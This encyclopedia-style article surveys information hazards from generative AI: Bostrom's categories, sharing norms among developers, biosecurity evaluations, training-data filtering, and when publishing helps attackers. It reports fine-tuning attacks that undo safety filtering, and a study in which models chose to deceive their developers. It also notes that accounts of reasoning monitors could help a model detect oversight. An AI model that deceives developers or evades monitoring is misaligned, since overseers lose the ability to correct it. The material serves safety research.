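# Information hazards from generative AI and the industry's norms for sharing safety knowledge

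## What an information hazard is

An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave the term its standard definition, with examples such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. Researchers have since applied the term to generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio, video, code or designs such as protein sequences. People who build and test these models learn which dangerous tasks a model can carry out and which tricks get past its defences. That knowledge could help a fraudster or a would-be bioterrorist. Others need much of the same knowledge to make AI safer, so companies, researchers and governments have had to work out rules for what to share and with whom.

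A generative AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and its developer cannot recall the copies once they are out. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the skill. Safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account monitoring, are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. People who have the weights can remove many of these safeguards fairly easily. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including things its developer would not want it to do for a stranger, such as breaking into a computer network.

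Developers hold most of this knowledge, including the weights, the results of internal tests and the records of attempted misuse. Academics want enough detail to check those results and build on them. Outside evaluators test models themselves or review a developer's own tests, often under agreements that limit what they may publish. Civil society groups want evidence they can use to hold companies to account, and governments want early warning of threats to public safety. Some companies, researchers and civil society groups meet in the Partnership on AI to agree on norms. Several of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models also have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum.

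### The definition and its limits

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His paper catalogues the ways this can happen. He deliberately left open how common the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

The restriction to true information excludes lies and mistakes. A false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe can kill people, but that is a different problem with different remedies. Bostrom also excluded commands. A dictator who orders an invasion spreads information with terrible results, but the harm comes from giving the order. Blueprints and model weights aren't statements that could be true or false, but they count as true information in a slightly looser sense, because they are accurate or because they work.

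An explainer written for Convergence Analysis points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe, because the term refers to a risk rather than a proven harm. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the explainer recommends the term "potential information hazard", since otherwise the label would apply to all of biology. It also notes that people often wrongly limit the term to facts that harm whoever learns them. Bostrom's list does include such facts, even the spoiled ending of a film, but in the cases that matter most for AI, one person learns something and other people are harmed as a result.

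Whether information is a hazard also depends on whom it could harm. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, that information is a hazard to the criminal, but most other people would welcome the arrest. A company and the public can likewise disagree about whether a leaked document is harmful.

Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether anyone should withhold it. Bostrom wrote that in many cases "the best response is no response", because ignorance has its own dangers and the benefits of knowledge may be so large that society still invests too little in it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an early survey of the risks of text-generating AI, similarly argues that revealing a sensitive truth can protect people as well as hurt them, and that the ethics of secrecy vary with the context.

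### How hazardous information travels

Bostrom distinguished six ways information can pass from one person to another. Four of them come up constantly in AI safety research, but the other two, what a statement signals about the speaker and how vividly the speaker describes something, matter little there.

A *data hazard* comes from specific, detailed information, such as the weights of a model with dangerous skills or the exact wording of a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. A person who gets either one can use it without understanding why it works.

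An *idea hazard* is a general idea that creates a risk even without detailed instructions. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to power a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to start others working on it. For generative AI, the nearest equivalent is an announcement that a model has completed some kind of cyberattack without human help. Even if the developer reveals nothing about the method, everyone with a comparable model learns that the attempt is worth the money.

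An *attention hazard* arises when drawing attention to information makes harm more likely, even if the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options to search through, and pointing out a particularly potent one shortens that search. An evaluation report that ranked the dangerous tasks at which a model performs best could have this effect even if every task came from a textbook. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* raises this concern about tests of models' biological knowledge, warning that reports on how AI might help someone create a biological threat could increase the risk the tests are meant to measure.

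*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how Japan inferred from the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and was inspired to start the programme it ran in the Second World War. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a programme of its own. Two episodes are too few to show how often this happens, but in both the harm came from public concern rather than a leaked technique. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately omits the citations from one paragraph, on the reasoning that each link to an already public hazard seems nearly harmless, while many such links together put dangerous details within everyone's reach.

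Attention hazards are also easy to overclaim, because almost any discussion of a danger draws attention to it, including the discussions from which defenders learn what to defend against. Someone who calls a detail an attention hazard therefore needs some reason to think that it would save an attacker real effort.

A *template hazard* comes from an example that others can imitate. Bostrom had in mind bad role models, as well as the working methods and organisational structures that one firm copies from another. Suppose investigators published a full account of how a fraud ring divided its work between people and chatbots. The account could help other criminals organise themselves the same way, even if they already knew every tool the ring used.

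Generative models complicate this because a model can pass on hazardous information by itself. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* describes how Lee Luda, a chatbot made by ScatterLab, disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Researchers estimated that at least 0.1% of samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, consisted of text copied word for word from the training data. Nobody can review each of a model's answers before it goes out, as an author or editor can with a paper or dataset.

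### Enemies and rivals

The hazard also depends on who gains from the knowledge. Bostrom uses the term *enemy hazard* for information that makes an actual or potential enemy stronger and so increases the threat that enemy poses. The standard case is military research, where a country develops a weapon, the design leaks, and the country's own soldiers end up facing the weapon. Capability evaluations carry a similar risk. Testers who look for the most dangerous thing a model can do may discover something new, and a hostile reader who obtains the finding no longer has to discover it independently.

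A *competitiveness hazard* needs no hostility at all. One party learns something and the other's position weakens, as when the rival applicant knew more and got the job. The loss of intellectual property is a special case. (Bostrom has a separate category, the development hazard, for technologies that might cause a severe accident or that lend themselves to abuse by all sorts of people, whatever the current rivalries. A good deal of the worry about AI belongs there as well.)

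AI developers often face both hazards in the same document. A technical account of how a company trains its models might help a criminal very little and a competitor a great deal. Anthropic made redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove what it described as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers cannot tell from a redaction alone whether it was made to keep a weapon from an attacker or to protect a lead over a rival.

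The difference matters because a competitor can be the right party to tell. If one developer finds a weakness that other companies' models probably share, telling those companies protects their users too. Bengio and colleagues call such knowledge an "area of mutual interest" and compare it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. The previous year's edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), made another exception, which concerns enemies rather than competitors. It lists some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as being of mutual interest, but cautions that methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system "could be sensitive to share".

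Some knowledge is both commercially valuable and dangerous to share. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Companies legitimately use the technique to make smaller versions of their own products, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that a malicious actor could use it to copy a model's core abilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. Know-how that makes such copying easier would help a rival catch up, and it would also help people who mean harm obtain a model without safeguards. A developer who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast can also cite the public interest as a reason not to help competitors speed up. That reason may be sincere, but it also serves the company's commercial interest, so outsiders should want more than the company's word for it. Bostrom makes the general point by quoting the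 physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets is the chief source of many insiders' power, and adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

### Deepfakes and the knowledge behind them

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so a deepfake isn't itself an information hazard, however much damage it does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a deepfake as AI-generated audio or visual content that shows people saying or doing things they never said or did, or events that never took place. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* also separates true from false information in text, with one category for true but sensitive information and another for false or misleading claims.

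Accurate knowledge about deepfakes can be an information hazard. An account of how to clone a voice convincingly could help someone deceive people, and so could a list of the cues that a detection tool relies on. The same facts can also help a newsroom train its staff to spot fakes or help an engineer repair the detector.

Fabricated sexual images of a real person can humiliate the victim even when every viewer knows they are fake. The images still fall outside the definition because the harm doesn't come from true information, although the methods used to make them fall within it.

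The two problems call for different remedies. Labeling a clip as synthetic can correct the false impression the clip gives. A working method for evading detection is just as useful to a forger with a label on it, so the people who have the method must decide who else gets it, in how much detail and when.

### Why science starts from openness

Scientists publish by default because publication lets other people check a result, repeat the experiment and find mistakes. Authors earn credit, and anyone can use the finding. The United States concluded in 1985 that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and Germany protects freedom of research in its Basic Law. The Frontier Model Forum gives similar reasons for openness about AI evaluations, saying that it raises public trust in the results and lets other researchers replicate studies and compare methods.

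But academic credit and funding rules also encourage researchers to publish, whether or not a result is hazardous. Lewis and colleagues note that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that the author held back, and that funders increasingly require researchers to put their data in the public domain.

Secrecy can also defeat its own purpose. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. Because no antitoxin was available, the journal agreed to their request to publish without depositing the genetic sequence. This restricted how many groups could work on a treatment and made it harder to learn how large the danger was. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the original findings on both how different the sequence was and whether antitoxins worked. This is one case,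 and a fairly mild one, since Lewis and colleagues judged the worst outcome to be a new weapon of terror and not a global catastrophe.

Bostrom's subtler argument for openness, itself about an information hazard, is that norms of truth-seeking and honest reporting are valuable and fragile, and convenient exceptions could weaken them. Someone might therefore accept that a particular truth is dangerous and still refuse to suppress it.

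Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them will infer that the information is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that imposing secrecy late can be counterproductive, since a public row over whether a paper should have appeared draws attention to the paper and shows bad actors which approaches the experts fear. Similarly, a developer that publicly demands the removal of a prompt for defeating its safeguards gives people reason to think that the prompt works.

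Besides censorship, people can respond to an information hazard by putting less effort into discovering certain things, or by choosing a format and an audience that lower the risk. Bostrom notes that the danger sometimes comes from partial information, in which case the remedy may be to publish more.

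## Which knowledge about generative AI can be hazardous

The Frontier Model Forum is a group of companies that build the most capable models. Its *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of safety information that these companies consider sensitive: vulnerabilities (such as tricks for getting past safeguards), threats (such as known attackers) and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The list leaves out model weights, training methods and ways of detecting synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered). A fuller list has six kinds of knowledge.

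| Knowledge | Who could misuse it | Who needs it for safety | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training methods | People who want a capable model without safeguards; rival companies and states | Researchers who study how models work and how to make safeguards last | No, once copies are out |
| Dangerous technical content that a model can output | People who want to build a weapon or break into a network but lack the skill | Biosecurity and computer security researchers | The developer can block further answers but can't take back earlier ones |
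| Capability evaluations and their questions | Attackers choosing a model or a topic; developers who want a flattering score | Developers, governments and outside evaluators | Partly: evaluators can write new questions, but readers keep what the old ones taught them |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Anyone with access to the model | Developers of similar models; security researchers | Often for a hosted model, hardly ever for an open-weight one |
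| Methods of detecting synthetic media | Forgers | Newsrooms, platforms and courts | Partly: engineers can update a detector, but earlier fakes keep circulating |
| Evidence about how fast AI research is accelerating | Competing companies and governments that want to speed up | Governments, outside evaluators and the public | No, though the evidence dates quickly |

Model weights are the clearest example of information that can cause irreversible harm, and developers guard them accordingly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, listed encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) among the new protections. Training methods mostly help competitors and states, because anyone who learns them still has to pay for the computing.

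Knowledge of a weakness in a safeguard is only as hazardous as the output the safeguard blocks. A trick that makes a weak model answer every question usually does little harm. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, says that this more capable model's responses occasionally contained potentially hazardous biology when the outer layer of safeguards was off. Knowing how to bypass that layer would be much more hazardous. The company that hosts the model can fix the weakness for all its users at once, but the same weakness in an open-weight model stays in every copy that people have downloaded.

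### Dangerous answers

Almost everything a model can tell a user about biology is harmless, but it is hard to define the small part that isn't. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) attempts to do so by dividing 542 test prompts, which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand, into three tiers. The top tier, with 249 prompts, covers knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain dangerous live pathogens. *BioTIER* recommends that developers keep this material out of training data and that models refuse to provide it to general users. The middle tier, with 149 prompts, covers laboratory methods with both good and bad uses, which verified scientists should be able to ask about. The other 144 prompts concern ordinary biology, including commonly known facts about frightening subjects, and models should always answer them.

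The paper also calls for different companies to set the same limits, because otherwise a patient user can get from one model what another refuses to provide.

Treating too much knowledge as hazardous also keeps people from getting answers to harmless questions. SecureBio has been repeating the test on released models, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one Anthropic model's score on the harmless prompts rising from about 37% to 57% in early November. Before then, the model failed to answer most of the questions that the specialists thought everyone should be free to ask.

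### The toxic-molecule study of 2022

The best-known demonstration that a generative model can produce dangerous designs began with an invitation to speak at a conference. Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, which specialises in protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, asked his company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Ekins and three co-authors, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, wrote in their 2022 paper that the thought "had never previously struck us". *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* notes that invitations to this conference often prompt speakers to think about misuse.

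The company had a model that proposed new molecules. Other models scored each proposal, rewarding a predicted medical effect and penalizing predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the team rewarded predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the system generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the range the researchers had set. Some were known chemical warfare agents, which were not in the training data. Many others were new, and the scoring model predicted that they would be more toxic than publicly known agents. The equipment was ordinary. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* mentions a 2015 Mac and open-source data.

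Ekins and his co-authors left the details of their method out of the published paper, though the journal's reviewers could see them. Spiez Laboratory had approved the manuscript before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut more from it. Publication took five months, and the journal released the paper before telling its authors. The FBI then called them, and they met with the White House and several other government bodies. Ekins credits the paper with getting people to take misuse more seriously, but questions whether publication "should have even happened".

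The authors and the journal withheld the means to repeat the run, a data hazard in Bostrom's terms, but they published an idea hazard by revealing that reversing one part of the scoring was enough. It's hard to see how they could have avoided this, because they wanted to warn other companies how easy the reversal was.

The numbers are less alarming than they sound because nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, concludes that the study showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model, but not whether the particular structures were toxic. Making them would have been a separate and difficult job. Kosal, an expert quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, points out that producing such substances and handling them safely takes sophisticated chemistry, and that this is harder still for a compound nobody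 has studied. The gap between designing a compound and making or testing it also holds back legitimate science. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect AI to make hypotheses almost free while physical testing stays expensive.

### How biological and chemical assessments have moved on

By 2025 the main worry had shifted from specialised models that design something new to general chatbots that help beginners do what experts already can. Fortune (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company was "more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with". This concern is about uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability and switched on the matching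 safeguards, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence of that capability.

Two studies have since measured uplift directly, with different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of AI help for beginners working in a real laboratory. According to Marshall and colleagues, the group with AI did not do significantly better overall but showed signs of an advantage on some steps. Many people in both groups failed to finish the whole workflow, which limited the trial's power to detect a difference. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners on computer-based tasks. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores.

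One plausible interpretation is that models were already good at answering questions but not at giving people practical laboratory skills. The laboratory result is also based on models from mid-2025. The best models have improved a great deal since then, so the result provides little evidence of how a beginner would do today.

During 2026 developers began asking whether a model could stand in for an expert. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons, but that it fell short of the company's higher threshold, which concerns experts and novel weapons. Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the higher threshold, and outside reviewers at MCNAIR examined that assessment. In September 2026 Anthropic also said it had blocked scientists who were using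 Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra more directly, according to the company's account quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Two leading experts in pandemic science, working in a secure setting, gave a version of the model without safeguards simple, open-ended prompts to see whether it would volunteer dangerous ideas that aren't public. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel threats. OpenAI published that conclusion but withheld the details, saying they might draw attention to harmful insights, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The reasoning is sound, but withholding the details means readers have to take a reassuring result on trust.

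### Why evaluators hide their questions

Publishing test questions can do harm in two ways. Developers train models on text from the web, so the questions and their answers may end up in the next model's training data, and that model can then score well from memory. If specialists in dangerous biology wrote the questions, the set also shows readers which knowledge those specialists think matters.

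One solution is to test for safer knowledge. WMDP-Bio, a widely used multiple-choice test, covers harmless knowledge that tends to go with the dangerous kind. Its makers have published the questions, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers must register to download a companion collection of 24,453 scientific documents on related subjects. Marshall and colleagues offer the BioTIER prompts to AI developers and publish the scores. They propose additional vetting for biosecurity specialists who want access to the top tier.

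For an internal test called Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published. The model must predict which hypotheses each experiment will support. Keeping the results secret prevents the model from answering from memory.

Keeping a test's questions private makes its flaws harder for outsiders to find. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then built a cleaner set of 868 questions by removing those that three other models could all answer from the choices alone. Both steps required access to the questions. If a company's private test has the same flaw, only the company and its chosen reviewers can notice it, and a developer with a commercial interest in a low danger score has little reason to look hard.

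### Filtering what models learn from

Models learn from published text, so anyone who publishes a hazardous fact also makes it available to future models. Developers can prevent this by filtering the fact out of their training data, without anyone having to withdraw the paper it appeared in.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well this works. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Their filter first flagged documents that contained at least two keywords from a list. A small classifier could then check whether each flagged document was really about dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as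 training.

The researchers compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one and with models that had instead received "circuit breaking", a treatment after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. On questions about dangerous biology without multiple-choice options, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities did not suffer. The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models, or training them further, on text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models.

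Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody puts in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a relevant passage. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

Ten thousand training steps are also inexpensive to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter at under $100, provided the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text is the main obstacle, since WMDP's makers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. That is why they published their code and models but not the collection of documents their filter had removed. An attacker could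 find each document separately, but having the collection would save most of the work.

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models trained on protein sequences, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore became more effective as models grew, but fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance for at most $80 of computing.

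A newer method may make filtered knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter out a subject and also actively suppress it during training. In their test, which used medical knowledge as a stand-in, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The model had only 1 billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether the advantage holds for a large one.

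In chemistry, leaving out hazardous data seems to work less well. The developers of *BatGPT-Chem*, a language model for chemical engineering, removed entries about toxic, addictive or explosive compounds, which came to 0.0002% of the data. But a model that predicts a numerical property can extend a trend beyond the examples it has seen, and the model in the 2022 study had already produced nerve agents that were missing from its training data. Campbell, Herington and White (2026) found in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* that omitting sensitive data did not prevent such extrapolation. Adding random errors to the sensitive data worsened the model's predictions there more than omitting it did. They tested this on a harmless property, how readily molecules dissolve in fats, and not on toxicity itself.

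There is also a political objection to these filters, which becomes stronger as the filters improve. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the tools for removing dangerous biology would work equally well for removing facts that a government dislikes. Someone who altered widely used public data could even influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

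### Writing about AI that misbehaves

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. This matters because a model might learn to deceive people or resist being shut down from the many stories, news reports and research papers on the web about AI systems that behave this way.

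Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers. Some scenarios resembled the invented documents, and others came from separate textbook material.

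| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios like the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The removal of existing discussion made a real difference, which supports the worry. The evidence from the extra stories of bad behaviour is shakier. They raised the rate by six percentage points on similar scenarios and not at all on the others. After all four models had been through the same further training in safety and helpfulness, the one that had read these stories chose the misaligned action *less* often than the one trained on ordinary text. (The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. When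 they added the stories only near the end of training, the harm did last.)

Stories of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it persisted. After the further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Average scores on general tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The models were small and answered simple questions with two options, and the team did only one training run for each condition, so the numbers may not hold for a leading commercial model.

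Still, the results give safety researchers little reason to keep quiet about how AI might go wrong. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and a developer can add them without anyone else's cooperation. Much of the text at issue is also fiction, which falls outside Bostrom's definition. Tice and colleagues make an exception for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. That would be an unusual information hazard, because the model itself would be the reader who might misuse the information.

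### Borderline cases

Zhang's results suggest that public facts can still be hazardous when a model helps someone use them. People in the control group had the whole internet and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, but they did far worse than the people with AI. People often say that a fact can't be hazardous if it is already public. O'Brien and colleagues make a version of this argument about models with search tools, saying that a person could use the same tool to find the information without the model. But a model can find, combine and explain public facts for someone who would otherwise have got stuck. That is a reason to restrict detailed help with a dangerous project, but not to refuse questions about commonly known facts, which Marshall and colleagues place in the tier that models should always answer.

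General warnings are usually easier to justify. OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them may encourage attackers, but it doesn't tell them where the flaws are, and defenders need the same warning to prepare. The 2022 study is an exception because its warning contained most of the idea.

Knowledge that a company calls dangerous is harder to judge when it is also commercially valuable. Anthropic limits the help that its Claude Fable 5 model gives with advanced machine learning. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi says the purpose is to keep rivals from using the model for work relevant to training frontier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the measures "frontier LLM development safeguards", and developers also use the word "safeguards" for protections against biological weapons. Both descriptions could be accurate.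 Commercial and safety secrecy overlapped before chatbots existed. Campbell and colleagues trace their field to a 2005 symposium on how companies could exchange chemical data without revealing their molecules. A company that is really concerned about safety should be willing to show the material to a government evaluator that does not sell models.

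## When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

In 2019, AI researchers debated whether publishing a powerful model helps attackers more than defenders. OpenAI had held back the largest version of GPT-2, fearing people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers could build a similar model anyway and that defenders needed a real one to study. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether such arguments hold for AI.

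The offence–defence balance of a piece of knowledge is how much it helps attackers compared with defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe count only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its scientific or economic value.

### Who gains from a publication

Attackers gain little from published research if they would have had the knowledge anyway, either by working it out or by hearing it from other attackers. They also gain little if they can't use it, because they never read research or lack the money, equipment or skills it requires. The people who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

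Which attackers benefit from a publication depends on what the researchers release. A new insight helps expert groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people who could not have written it from the paper, and model weights help people who can't afford to train one themselves.

Defenders also have to be able to use the knowledge, and it helps them less if they already had it. They benefit from a warning about one of many hidden weaknesses, but learn nothing new from a warning about the only obvious way to misuse a technology. Even new knowledge protects people only if an effective fix exists, somebody works on it, and it reaches those at risk. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) finds that attack papers in AI security often outnumber defence papers and win more recognition, and that a good defence may still go unused for lack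 of engineering and maintenance.

Attackers also differ in how much withholding an AI model delays them. The mathematical analysis in Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) is based on the idea that withholding delays only those who have no other way to get an equivalent model. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal a model or use a foreign rival's, while a small hospital's security team can do neither. In Commey's baseline, which uses assumed numbers, sophisticated adversaries take an average of 1.05 years to get an equivalent model and scattered defenders take 1.43 years. If each group's chance of success stays constant over time, an adversary has a 39% chance of still lacking the model after a year and a defender has a 50% chance. Immediate release would then add more to the defenders' abilities than to the adversaries'.

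But opportunists who use whatever is free have almost no other way to get what is released, so they gain nearly the full benefit of a release. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, and found that each was best for some set of inputs.

### Why software is a special case

Security researchers tend to publish the software flaws they find, and for good reasons. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Other people would probably find the flaw even if it weren't published. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these facts together make a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

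Publishing technical details can help attackers more than defenders when defenders can't easily act on them. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge could help someone make weapons material but wouldn't help anyone protect themselves from a nuclear attack.

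Attackers who use AI often exploit ordinary social habits, which nobody can fix with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The vulnerability was people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up.

Detection is only a partial defense. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that after a detector had screened out the articles it could catch, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of the new examples. Detecting faked voices might also require surveillance of phone calls, and the detector would sometimes flag real people. When the defenders are large technology companies, they gain less from someone else publishing a discovery because they are often the best able to make it themselves.

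Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They reasoned from the features of the field and did not measure harm. Biology seems to fit their conclusion, though. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

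Whether publishing a flaw helps attackers more than defenders depends mainly on whether defenders can fix it. Some AI flaws are easy to fix, while some software flaws stay open for years. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews how AI has changed the search for software flaws. It reports that outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that large programmes sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% in programmes that selected their reports carefully or worked within the owner's own process. The programmes also differed in other ways, so how the flaws were reported may not explain the whole gap. Even once a patch exists, it can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines in large organisations.

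The evidence is more encouraging for flaws that defenders do fix. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms without access. Attackers did not exploit noticeably more of the firms' flaws within three months of disclosure than before. The data rule out a doubling of attacks but are too thin to rule out a moderate rise. They also provide little evidence about unfixed flaws, and Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones within a month, most of them still undisclosed.

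### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much depends on the fix. Suppose a flaw causes 2 units of harm for every month that attackers know about it and can use it. Attackers will find it on their own at month 6. Defenders will notice it at month 8 if nobody tells them, and they need one month to repair it.

| What the discoverer does | Harm if defenders can repair the flaw | Harm over 24 months if nobody can |
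|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 2 | 48 |
| Says nothing | 6 | 36 |
| Tells only the defenders | 0, if the secret holds | 36, if the secret holds |

If a flaw can be repaired, publishing it immediately gives attackers one month to exploit it before the repair, resulting in 2 units of harm. Silence gives them three months, from month 6 to month 9, resulting in 6 units. If nobody can repair the flaw, publication gives attackers all 24 months, while silence delays them for the first six months and prevents 12 units of harm.

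The best choice depends on when attackers would find the repairable flaw. If they would find it in month 8, silence would lead to 2 units of harm, the same as publication. If they would find it later, silence would be the better choice. If they would find it on the same day as the discoverer, telling only the defenders would also lead to 2 units of harm, so secrecy would have no benefit.

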